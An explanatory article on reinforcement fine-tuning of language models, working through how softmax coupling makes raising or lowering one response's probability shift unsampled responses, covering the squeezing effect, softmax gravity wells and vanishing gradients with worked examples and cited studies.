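# How raising or lowering the probability of some responses changes the others when language models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

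## What does it mean to raise or lower the probability of a response?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Developers first train the network on a huge body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on much less data so that it follows instructions, answers in ways people prefer or gets more problems right. Much of this fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, a person or a program scores them, and an update to the network makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

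The probabilities of all the answers a model could give to a prompt always add up to one, so no answer can become more probable unless others become less probable, and vice versa. Reinforcement learning therefore also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody scored. Some of these changes are harmless or even useful, but others can make a correct answer less probable.

### From scores to probabilities

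Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. It can be positive or negative, and it means nothing on its own. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the sum:

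p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Each additional point of difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72. No token's probability ever reaches zero. Since every logit appears in the denominator, changing one changes all the probabilities.

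In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy. The usual notation is π_θ(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x under a model with parameters θ (the adjustable numbers in the network).

### From tokens to whole responses

A response is a whole sequence of tokens, from the first to the one that ends the answer. The model never computes its probability in one go. It picks a first token, adds it to the text, computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text, picks again, and so on. The probability of the response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as in the compact statement that Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give:

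π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) × π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

If the toy model gives A a probability of 0.665 as the first token and then, having written A, gives B a probability of 0.5, the response "A B" has a probability of 0.665 × 0.5, or about 0.33. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 1 in 28,500. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

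Each factor comes from its own softmax, in its own context, so Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the logits for a response as a table with one column per position and apply the softmax to each column separately. Much of the reasoning about side effects uses a simpler picture, in which every possible response has a single logit and one softmax covers them all. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar picture by comparing fine-tuning on a single prompt to a multi-armed bandit, the textbook problem of a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Each response is one arm, and producing the response is pulling it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) makes a practical argument for treating the whole response as one action, since the reward normally arrives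 only when the response is complete.

The simple picture, a single softmax with one free logit per response, is an idealisation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and they are far from independent. Hu and colleagues list this huge space of correlated actions among the differences between a language model and an ordinary bandit. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" share their opening words, so the products that give their probabilities share their first factors, and an update that makes those words more probable helps both. Even responses with no words in common depend on the same parameters, so an update that changes the probability of one can change the other's too. The softmax arithmetic is exact for the simple model but only a guide for a real network, and experiments have to show how accurate it is.

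### The update

Nearly all the training methods in this field change the parameters in the same way. For a sampled response y they take a step

θ ← θ + η · w · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases the log-probability of y fastest. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The step raises the probability of y if the weight w is positive and lowers it if w is negative. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes several methods in this form to show that they differ in where the samples come from and in what determines the weight. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the same expression.

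The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single weight on the response pushes every token in the same direction. If a wrong solution has nine sound steps and one slip, training lowers the probability of all ten steps. Some methods soften this by giving each token its own weight. The push on a token also depends on how probable the token already is. Zhang and colleagues show that when the logits themselves are the adjustable parameters, a step changes the sampled token's logit by η · w · (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. If η · w is 1, sampling A in the toy model raises its logit by 0.335, while sampling the rare token C raises C's by 0.910. The same step also moves the logits of the tokens that the model did not sample.

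### What sets the weight

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest case. People or some other source supply good responses, and each gets a weight of 1, so no response has a negative weight. In a similar method, the model writes the responses itself. Those with a correct final answer get a weight of 1, and the rest get a weight of 0, which removes them from training.

REINFORCE, which dates back to a 1992 paper by Williams, weights each sample's update by its reward minus a baseline. This weight is called the advantage. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards or, in a variant that Ahmadian and colleagues favour, the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. Samples with rewards below the baseline get negative weights, so the update pushes their probabilities down. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a quarter of the model's answers are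 correct. Without a baseline, correct samples get a weight of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With a baseline of 0.25, the weights become 0.75 and −0.25, so each wrong sample now pushes its own probability down. Averaged over the model's own samples, the two versions change the parameters identically. The average of ∇ log π over those samples is Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. The baseline does reduce the random variation in individual updates.

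Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the mean reward of a group of responses as its baseline. The model produces several responses to one prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all four responses are wrong, or all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. The original version of GRPO also has a penalty, which still applies in this case, that pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training.

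GRPO also limits updates by clipping, a method taken from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Clipping compares a sampled token's current probability with its probability when the model produced it. With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, the update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.50 to 0.60, and stops lowering it once it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40. Clipping may matter less than one would expect from the formula. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of samples, so the two probabilities were equal and clipping never took effect. In the PPO experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, on models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, it took effect less than 5 per cent of the time. Clipping also applies only to tokens in the samples, so it does not directly limit how far the probability of any other token may move.

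Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model, works on pairs. For each prompt there is a preferred response and a rejected one. The preferred response gets a positive weight and the rejected one a negative weight of exactly the same size, namely

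β · σ( r(rejected) − r(preferred) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The "implicit reward" r is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the current model than under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are usually the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and σ gives 0.5. When the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the factor is about 0.12. When it is 2 lower, the factor is about 0.88, so pairs in the wrong order get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can make the model degenerate. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls proportionally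 more.

### Where samples come from, and how to measure the result

A sample is on-policy if it comes from the current model and off-policy if it comes from an older version, another model or a person. On-policy samples tend to be responses that already have fairly high probability under the model, whereas off-policy samples, as Ren and Sutherland point out, often have low probability. A sample becomes more off-policy with each update to the model. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers, which were sampled from the initial model in one run and from the current model in another. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the run with fresh answers did clearly better later.

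Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For one next-token distribution it is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The toy model's entropy is 0.83, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. On their 164 problems the model solved 28.8 per cent with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100. One problem that they show had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which looks like failure at k = 1 but gives a chance of about 39 per cent at k = 100. (To estimate the measure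 they drew 200 samples per problem and computed the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one, because putting the observed success rate into the simple formula gives a biased answer.)

When k is large, pass@k reflects correct responses that the model produces only rarely, which pass@1 mostly misses. Training can affect the two measures differently. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their 7-billion-parameter model better at reaching the right answer by majority vote among its samples but did not improve pass@k.

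### The responses that nobody sampled

GRPO with a group of 64 responses assigns a weight to each of the 64, and DPO assigns weights to the two responses in a pair. The update also changes the probabilities of all the other responses to the prompt, which have no weight of their own and may include every correct one.

Zhou and colleagues consider difficult mathematics questions, on which all of a model's samples may be wrong. They argue that training should then raise the probability of samples whose reasoning makes the correct answer more likely and lower the probability of those whose reasoning makes it less likely, even though both end in a wrong answer. They warn that choosing the wrong samples to raise or lower "can lead to unintended effects", which they attribute to the softmax. A step that lowers the probability of a wrong answer does not specify where the lost probability should go.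 It could go to the right answer, to a different wrong answer or in tiny amounts to a thousand answers. Similarly, a step that raises the probability of a right answer does not specify which responses should become less likely.

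## What happens to the other responses when one is raised or lowered?

When training lowers the probability of one response, the others together gain exactly what it loses. Many of them can still become less probable, even though nobody penalised them, because a gradient step changes every logit. If training changed only the penalised response's logit, each of the others would gain a little. The two calculations are easy to confuse, and Zhou and colleagues use both in the same paper for different arguments.

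### Changing a single logit

Suppose the logit of response k changes by δ and all the other logits stay where they are. Call this a logit shift. Write Z for the denominator of the softmax, the sum of exp(z_j) over all responses. Only one term of that sum changes, from exp(z_k) to exp(z_k + δ), so the new denominator is

Z′ = Z + exp(z_k) · (e^δ − 1)

Dividing by Z, and remembering that p_k = exp(z_k) / Z, gives

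Z′ / Z = 1 + p_k · (e^δ − 1)

For any other response i the numerator, exp(z_i), is the same as before. Its new probability is therefore

p_i′ = p_i / (1 + p_k · (e^δ − 1))

The divisor is the same for every i, so the probabilities of all the other responses grow or shrink by the same factor, and the ratios among them stay fixed. When δ is small, e^δ − 1 is close to δ, so p_i changes by about −p_i · p_k · δ.

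Suppose a prompt has only five possible responses, with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the fifth response's logit by 1 reduces its probability from 0.030 to 0.011 and multiplies the other four probabilities by 1.019. Lowering the first response's logit by 1 instead reduces its probability from 0.60 to 0.36 and multiplies the other four by 1.61. Changing a likely response's logit affects the other probabilities far more than changing an unlikely response's logit by the same amount.

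Zhou and colleagues work through a case in which one logit is raised and another is lowered, and the probabilities of all the other responses again change by a common factor. They point out that raising and lowering a logit by the same amount have unequal effects. In the example, raising the first logit by 1 multiplies the other four probabilities by 0.49, while lowering it by 1 multiplies them by 1.61, which is a smaller change. They also conclude that lowering the probability of wrong answers will not achieve much unless the model already gives the right answer a high probability. This follows from the common factor, because a right answer with a probability of 0.001 gets only about a thousandth of the probability taken from a wrong one.

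### Taking a gradient step

Training doesn't shift one logit. It follows the gradient of log p_k, which depends on all of them. Assume for now that every response has its own logit and that training can adjust each logit freely. The log-probability of response k is

log p_k = z_k − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) / Z, which is p_j. So the derivative of log p_k is 1 − p_k with respect to its own logit and −p_j with respect to every other logit. Write s for the learning rate times the weight, positive for raising and negative for lowering. The step changes the logits by

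Δz_k = s · (1 − p_k)

Δz_j = −s · p_j, for every j other than k

In vector notation this is s · (e_k − p), where p is the list of probabilities and e_k is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. A step that lowers the probability of response k raises every other logit, with the largest increases for the most likely responses.

These logit changes also change the denominator. To first order, which means leaving out terms that shrink with the square of the step, log Z changes by the average of the logit changes, weighted by the probabilities:

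Δ log Z = Σ_j p_j · Δz_j = s · p_k − s · Σ_j p_j² = s · (p_k − S)

S, the sum of the squared probabilities, is called the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent samples are the same response. S is near 1 when one response has nearly all the probability and near 0 when the probability is spread across many responses.

The change in log p_i is Δz_i minus the change in log Z. For a response i other than k this gives

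Δ log p_i = −s · p_i − s · (p_k − S) = s · (S − p_i − p_k)

and for k itself

Δ log p_k = s · (1 − p_k) − s · (p_k − S) = s · (1 − 2p_k + S)

The last bracket equals (1 − p_k)² plus the squares of all the other probabilities, so it is never negative. A small step therefore always moves p_k in the intended direction. Multiplying a change in log-probability by the probability gives the change in probability.

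When a step lowers the probability of response k, another response i gains probability only if p_i + p_k is greater than the threshold S in the formula. If the sum is below S, response i loses probability too. When a step raises the probability of k, these effects reverse, so every other response with p_i + p_k below S gains probability along with k.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same expression in the proof of a lemma. They assume that the gradients of different responses' logits are at right angles and have the same squared length, C, so the gradients of log p_i and log p_k have an inner product of C · (S − p_i − p_k). They use this to argue that training on an unlikely sample has a negligible effect on the other responses, but the expression doesn't support that in general. As p_k approaches zero, the inner product approaches C · (S − p_i), which is tiny if thousands of responses share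 the probability but can be large if one response dominates.

### Five responses worked through

For the five probabilities above, S is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0049 + 0.0009 = 0.4158. The table compares three ways of lowering a response. Its figures are calculated from the formulas rather than measured in an experiment. They are first-order changes per unit of shift or step, so a step of 0.01 would produce changes a hundredth as large.

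| Response | Probability | Logit shift lowering the fifth | Gradient step lowering the fifth | Gradient step lowering the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.018 | +0.129 | −0.129 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.006 | −0.037 | +0.077 |
| Third | 0.10 | +0.003 | −0.029 | +0.028 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | +0.002 | −0.022 | +0.018 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.006 |

The logit shift makes all four remaining responses more likely, while the gradient step makes only the first more likely. In the gradient step, the first response gains about three times as much probability as the fifth loses, and the rest of that gain comes from the second, third and fourth. If one of those three were the correct answer, penalising the fifth, a wrong answer with a probability of 3 per cent, would have made the correct answer less likely and the first response, which might also be wrong, more likely.

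This happens because a step of size 1 that lowers the fifth response reduces its logit by 0.97 but raises the first logit by 0.60 and the second by only 0.20. The fifth response is so rare that its fall frees very little probability. Most of the first response's gain comes from the other responses, because its logit rises more than theirs. These are first-order figures, but the pattern also holds when computed exactly. A full step of 1 takes the first response's probability from 0.60 to 0.71 and the fifth's from 0.03 to 0.007, so the first gains about five times what the fifth loses.

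If the step instead lowers the first response, which is the mode (the response the model is currently most likely to give), all the others gain. This is true of any distribution. S is an average of the probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities, so it can't be larger than the biggest of them. If k is the mode, p_k is therefore at least S, and every other response is over the threshold. If k is some other response, the mode is over the threshold and gains.

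If the mode's probability is above about 0.618, a small step that lowers any other response raises only the mode. S is then larger than 0.618², or about 0.382, while all the other responses share less than 0.382, so no two of their probabilities can add up to S. In language models, the most likely next token often has a probability above 0.618.

Raising one response can also raise others that were not rewarded. A gradient step that raises the fifth response reverses every sign in its column of the table. The first response, which is the mode, loses 0.129, but the fifth gains only 0.041. The second gains nearly as much, 0.037. This side effect disappears with larger steps, because the rewarded response soon gains more probability than the mode can lose. At a step of 3, computed exactly, the fifth response rises to 0.62 and the other four fall.

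### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland analyse lowering in logistic regression with many classes, which is simple enough to give exact results for steps of any size. A fixed function turns the input into a vector of features, and training adjusts only the layer of weights that turns those features into one logit per class. A gradient step on class k changes the logits by exactly s · (e_k − p), as with free logits, except that s also includes the squared length of the feature vector.

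For any starting distribution, the class that the step lowers provably loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining classes provably gains probability. The lowered class loses probability because its logit is the only one that falls. The most likely remaining class gains because its logit rises at least as much as any other, so its exponential grows faster than the softmax denominator.

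What happens to the rest depends on the shape of the distribution:

- If all classes are equally likely, they all gain the same amount. With five classes at 0.20 and a step of size 1, the penalised one falls to 0.084 and the other four rise to 0.229.
- If the distribution is mildly uneven, more likely classes tend to gain and less likely ones tend to lose. Ren and Sutherland present this as a trend without a guarantee.
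- If one class has nearly all the probability, every class except that one loses. They derive this by an approximation, which treats the dominant class as the whole denominator.

The threshold rule makes the trend for mildly uneven distributions more precise. For small steps, an unpenalised class gains probability if it is above S − p_k and loses if it is below. Suppose four classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so that S is 0.365. Lowering the third sets the threshold at 0.215, so the first and second classes both gain. Lowering the fourth sets it at 0.315, so the second class loses and only the first gains. Larger steps move the threshold, but there is still only one, because each unpenalised class's probability is multiplied by exp(−s · p_i) divided by a number that all classes share. When s is negative, this factor increases with p_i.

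Ren and Sutherland call this pattern the squeezing effect: lowering one response moves probability mainly to the most likely response, while many responses that nobody penalised also lose probability. They describe the effect as worse when the penalised response was already unlikely. In the table, this holds for the losses among responses that are neither penalised nor the most likely. Lowering the second response, which starts at 0.20, reduces the third, fourth and fifth by a total of 0.027. Lowering the fifth, which starts at 0.03, reduces the second, third and fourth by a total of 0.088.

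Their further claim that the mode rises more when the penalised class is less likely is not true in general. Lowering the second response raises the mode by 0.231, while lowering the fifth raises it by 0.129. The share of the mode's gain that comes from unpenalised responses does increase, from about 12 per cent when the step lowers the second response to 68 per cent when it lowers the fifth. An already improbable response has little probability to lose, so most of what the mode gains comes from the other responses.

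A larger learning rate or a longer feature list increases all of these effects more than proportionally, because the logit changes are exponentiated.

### Simulated cases

Ren and Sutherland also ran the logistic regression with random features, 50 classes and a learning rate of 0.5, and compared the distribution before and after a single step. When a step raised the probability of class 21, the probabilities of all the other classes fell. The threshold formula predicts this if the rewarded class starts above S, but a large step can also cause it when the class starts lower.

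They then simulated lowering the probability of one class. When the distribution was nearly flat, with every class at about 0.02, the penalised class fell sharply and the probability it lost spread evenly over the others. In a more realistic distribution, classes 5 to 11 had most of the probability and class 11 was the most likely. When they lowered class 11, the probability it lost went to the next most likely classes (6, 9 and 10), and the remaining classes hardly changed.

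The last case started from the same distribution but lowered class 42, whose probability was only about 0.00001. Class 11 rose strongly and all the others fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10. Because class 42 had so little probability to lose, almost all of class 11's gain came from classes other than 42. The effect was even more obvious with 1,000 classes, though Ren and Sutherland suspect that the effective step size had also increased. They note that language models usually have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

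Mouiche and Bahi (2026) repeated these five cases in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, a preprint on preference training. They report the same concentration on the mode, but their result for the last 50-class case is hard to reconcile with the strong rise that Ren and Sutherland saw. They write that the update "effectively freezes" after a negative step on a very unlikely class, and they report a largest change of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The starting distribution may explain the difference. If the mode already has 0.999999 of the probability, it can't gain more than a millionth, however strongly the step favours it. The amount of probability that moves evidently depends on the set-up.

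Mouiche and Bahi then add a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that shortens the step when the penalised class is already improbable. In the logistic regression, a shorter step reduces the side effects but, to first order, does not change their proportions, because every change shrinks by the same factor.

### What changes in a real network

In a real network the logits share parameters, and Ren and Sutherland account for this by splitting the effect of a training step into three factors. Suppose the model takes a step on a training example u, and the question is how its log-probabilities change on another example o. To first order,

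Δ log π(o) = −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

This is the chain rule. The step changes the parameters, the parameters change the logits on example o, and these logits determine the log-probabilities.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. For a loss that raises response k, G is p − e_k, the difference between the model's prediction and the target. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits on o and those on u. It measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits on one example also moves them on the other. A converts logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting the weighted average of the logit changes, and it depends only on the model's current probabilities on o. Ren (2025) develops the idea further in a doctoral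 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calling the three factors prediction gap, similarity and normalisation, and comparing the result to the analysis of forces on an object.

The earlier formulas are special cases. If o and u are the same prompt and K is the identity matrix, multiplying out the three factors gives s · (S − p_i − p_k) again. The −p_i comes from the prediction gap and the S − p_k from normalisation. A logit shift pushes only one logit, which leaves just the −p_k term.

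K makes real networks harder to predict. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label 4 for other images of a 4, and also for images of a 9, since many 9s look like 4s. Predictions for images that look nothing like the training image hardly change. These effects add up over a training run, so the network gives noticeable probability to the label 9 for images of a 4.

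Similarity between responses can also undo the squeezing effect. Suppose the first and fifth of the five responses are close paraphrases, so that a push on one logit carries over to the other at 80 per cent of its strength. Lowering the fifth would have increased the first logit by 0.60, but the push on the fifth logit now also reduces the first by 0.78. Per unit of step, the first response loses 0.066 in probability and the fifth loses 0.013, while the second, third and fourth gain 0.053, 0.017 and 0.009. These figures are again simple arithmetic, based on an invented similarity. The most likely response falls, and responses that squeezing would have reduced rise. The guarantee that the most likely remaining class gains therefore applies only to a single softmax with separate logits. The other guarantee, that the response being pushed down does fall, still holds in a weaker form. In any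 network, a small enough step down the gradient of a response's log-probability lowers the probability of that response.

For text, the decomposition must cover many softmaxes, one per position. Ren and Sutherland compute each token's probability from the earlier tokens of the given response, so the model never has to sample. The change at one position of an observed response is then the sum of contributions from every token of the training response, each with its own K. Two responses can therefore be similar at some positions and not at others.

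They looked for these effects in supervised fine-tuning of small models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses from each of two public preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of various other responses to 500 of the prompts. The training responses kept becoming more likely. Paraphrases of them and unrelated but ordinary English sentences became slightly more likely at first and later less likely. Randomly shuffled words became less likely from the start.

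Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Similarity to the training responses raises a response's probability, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything else. Shuffled words have little in common with the training responses, so normalisation lowers their probability with little to offset it. Ren's thesis supports this explanation with a comparison in which random English sentences tended to start falling earlier than preferred responses to other prompts, which resemble the training responses more closely. Ren and Sutherland explain less fully why the paraphrases fall later. They attribute it to the prediction gap shrinking as the model learns its training responses. But the prediction gap multiplies the whole expression, so if it shrank evenly it would weaken both effects equally and couldn't turn a rise into a fall. The gap must also change direction, or the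 other two factors must change.

Responses can be similar in this sense without being similar in meaning. The models treated texts written by ChatGPT as very similar to one another regardless of what they said. Paraphrases that kept the format of a response but changed its meaning usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning but changed the format.

Using the decomposition over thousands of steps requires an assumption about how K changes. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than a common assumption in the theory of very wide networks, that K hardly changes. In the digit network, they could compute K directly for 200 images over 1,000 passes through the data. The first 30 or so passes were messy. After that, the size of K still changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits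 influenced which stayed mostly the same. The changes late in training, the phase most like fine-tuning, were much smaller than those at the beginning.

Calculating K directly for the language models would have taken too much computation, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of positions. Ren and Sutherland instead divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of A and G, which gives a lower bound on the size of K (multiplied by the learning rate). This bound stayed fairly stable during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. That is weaker evidence than the digit experiment, since K could vary a lot above a steady lower bound. The bound also doesn't measure the direction of the changes, which matters most for predicting whether a response gains or loses probability, so they tracked the average direction separately and found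 it fairly stable too.

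## When does rewarding a correct response fail or backfire?

A small step that raises the probability of one correct response can still lower the model's overall success rate, depending on which other responses lose probability. In the earlier example, the five responses have probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. If only the fifth is correct, a gradient step that raises it increases the success rate by 0.041 per unit of step. If the first is also correct, perhaps because it reaches the same answer by a more familiar route, the success rate starts at 0.63 and the same step lowers it by 0.088 per unit. The fifth response still gains 0.041, but the first loses 0.129, and the three wrong responses gain the difference.

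In an exact calculation, a step of 1 lowers the success rate from 0.63 to 0.56, but a step of 3 raises it to 0.73, because by then the fifth response has most of the probability. Continuing to train on this one sample would therefore undo the damage on this prompt. But fine-tuning usually takes small steps on many prompts, so training may move to other prompts before that happens.

### Why fresh samples are safer on average

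When the model generates its own samples, it produces the first response 60% of the time and the fifth only 3% of the time. Raising the first response's probability increases the success rate by 0.123 per unit of step size, even after counting the small drop in the fifth's probability. Raising the fifth's probability lowers the success rate by 0.088. If correct samples have a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average change is 0.60 × 0.123 − 0.03 × 0.088, or about +0.071 per unit of step size.

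This holds for any rewards. Write J for the expected reward on a prompt:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y)

The gradient of the expected reward J is Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x). This is the average update when we sample responses from the current model and weight each one's log-probability gradient by its reward. To first order, a step along this gradient with a small learning rate η changes J by η · ‖∇J‖². This can't be negative, so to first order the average update never lowers the expected reward.

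The guarantee holds only for small steps on fresh samples, and only on average over those samples. A single batch can still lower the success rate by chance, and when training covers many prompts, the guarantee applies only to the mean reward across all of them. It doesn't cover hand-picked samples. If a developer adds an expert's solution to every batch, and the model would have produced that solution 3 times in 100, the update that lowers the success rate happens with every batch instead of only when the model samples that solution.

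### The gravitational pull of softmax

A higher expected reward doesn't have to mean a higher probability for the best response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: the best one earns 1, a decent one earns 0.8 and a useless one earns 0. Their probabilities are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, so the expected reward is 0.65. With free logits, the exact gradient of J with respect to a response's logit is

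p_a · (r_a − J)

This gives logit changes of 0.0175 for the best response, 0.1125 for the decent one and −0.13 for the useless one. Subtracting their probability-weighted average (0.059) gives log-probability changes of −0.042, +0.053 and −0.189. The expected reward rises by 0.030 per unit of step size, yet the best response becomes less likely, even without sampling error. The best response earns the most reward, but the factor p_a makes its logit grow less than a sixth as fast as the decent one's.

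Plain right-or-wrong rewards can have the same effect. In the five-response example with the first and fifth correct, the exact gradient changes the fifth's log-probability by −0.088. This matches the earlier number because the same inner product of two gradients gives both how raising the fifth response's log-probability affects the success rate and how raising the success rate affects that log-probability.

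Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, studied this problem in multi-armed bandits. They used exact gradients to train policies from 20 random starting points on bandits with six arms and random rewards. After 30,000 steps, some policies gave the best arm a probability of at least 0.99, while others had stalled and still mostly picked a worse arm. The stalled policies eventually reached the best arm, as theory guarantees, but took orders of magnitude longer. In a bandit with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, Mei and colleagues mapped a region near the policy that always picks the 0.9 arm, where exact gradients lower the probability of the best arm. They call such regions softmax gravity wells.

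They also prove a lower bound on the time it takes to leave one. For any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies that cannot get away before

t = C / (Δ · p_best)

where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards, p_best is the best arm's starting probability and C is a positive constant. The three-response example shows why the wait is long. Once the useless response has disappeared, leaving the best response at, say, 0.05 and the decent one at 0.95, the best response does gain again, but its log-probability grows by only 0.018 per unit of step. Raising the learning rate or normalising the gradient did not work well even in simple bandits. Mei and colleagues recommend replacing the softmax with another function that weakens the factor p_a, which is hardly practical for a language model that developers have already pretrained with a softmax.

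Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, show that when a policy gives nearly all its probability to one action, the random variation in its updates nearly vanishes along with the expected update, so sampling noise does little to move the policy away from that action. The usual update for a sampled action k is (r − b) · (e_k − p), where r is the reward, b is the baseline, e_k is the one-hot vector for k, and p is the vector of action probabilities. If k has a probability of nearly 1, then e_k − p is nearly zero, whatever the reward. They mention pretraining on a different task as one way a policy can reach this state.

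Garg and colleagues drop the p and use (r − b) · e_k, the logit shift of the previous section, which changes only the sampled action's logit. If b equals the expected reward, both updates have the same average, because the missing term averages to p times the average of r − b, which is zero. Near a corner, however, noise in the reward still moves the logit, so the policy can leave the corner. A baseline above every reward also helps, since it moves the policy towards a more even distribution. This update did as well as the usual one or better in bandits and other standard reinforcement learning problems, but Garg and colleagues did not try it on language models.

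### Vanishing gradients

The gradient p_a · (r_a − J) is also small when all the likely responses earn about the same reward. For language models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the length of the response, γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If σ is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if the model's responses are all bad. In the simple picture with free logits, a prompt with a success rate of 0.001 has a gradient with a norm of at most 0.002. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the update when a group contains a correct response. But at this success rate, 94 per cent of groups of 64 responses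 contain no correct response.

Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small models (GPT-2 and T5-base). In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied between responses. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward (σ) and the size of its change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On film reviews from IMDB, where most prompts with a small σ already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

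Poor exploration could also explain these results, since a model can't learn from a good response that it never samples. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained networks to accept several labels for each item, then rewarded a single label. For some items, the network had learned not to give the rewarded label. On these items, reinforcement learning didn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, but supervised fine-tuning quickly did.

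For a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning needs time of at least the order of 1/σ², while supervised fine-tuning needs at most the order of ln(1/σ). A case with a single correct response, whose starting probability is p, shows why. In on-policy training, the model has to produce the response before it can learn from it, so the response's log-probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to its current probability, and the time it takes to become likely is roughly proportional to 1/p. Supervised training uses the response at every step, so its probability grows by a steady factor and the time is roughly proportional to ln(1/p). If p is 0.001, 1/p is 1,000 and ln(1/p) is about 7. The 1/p in the bound by Mei and colleagues also arises because the model has to produce a response before learning from it.

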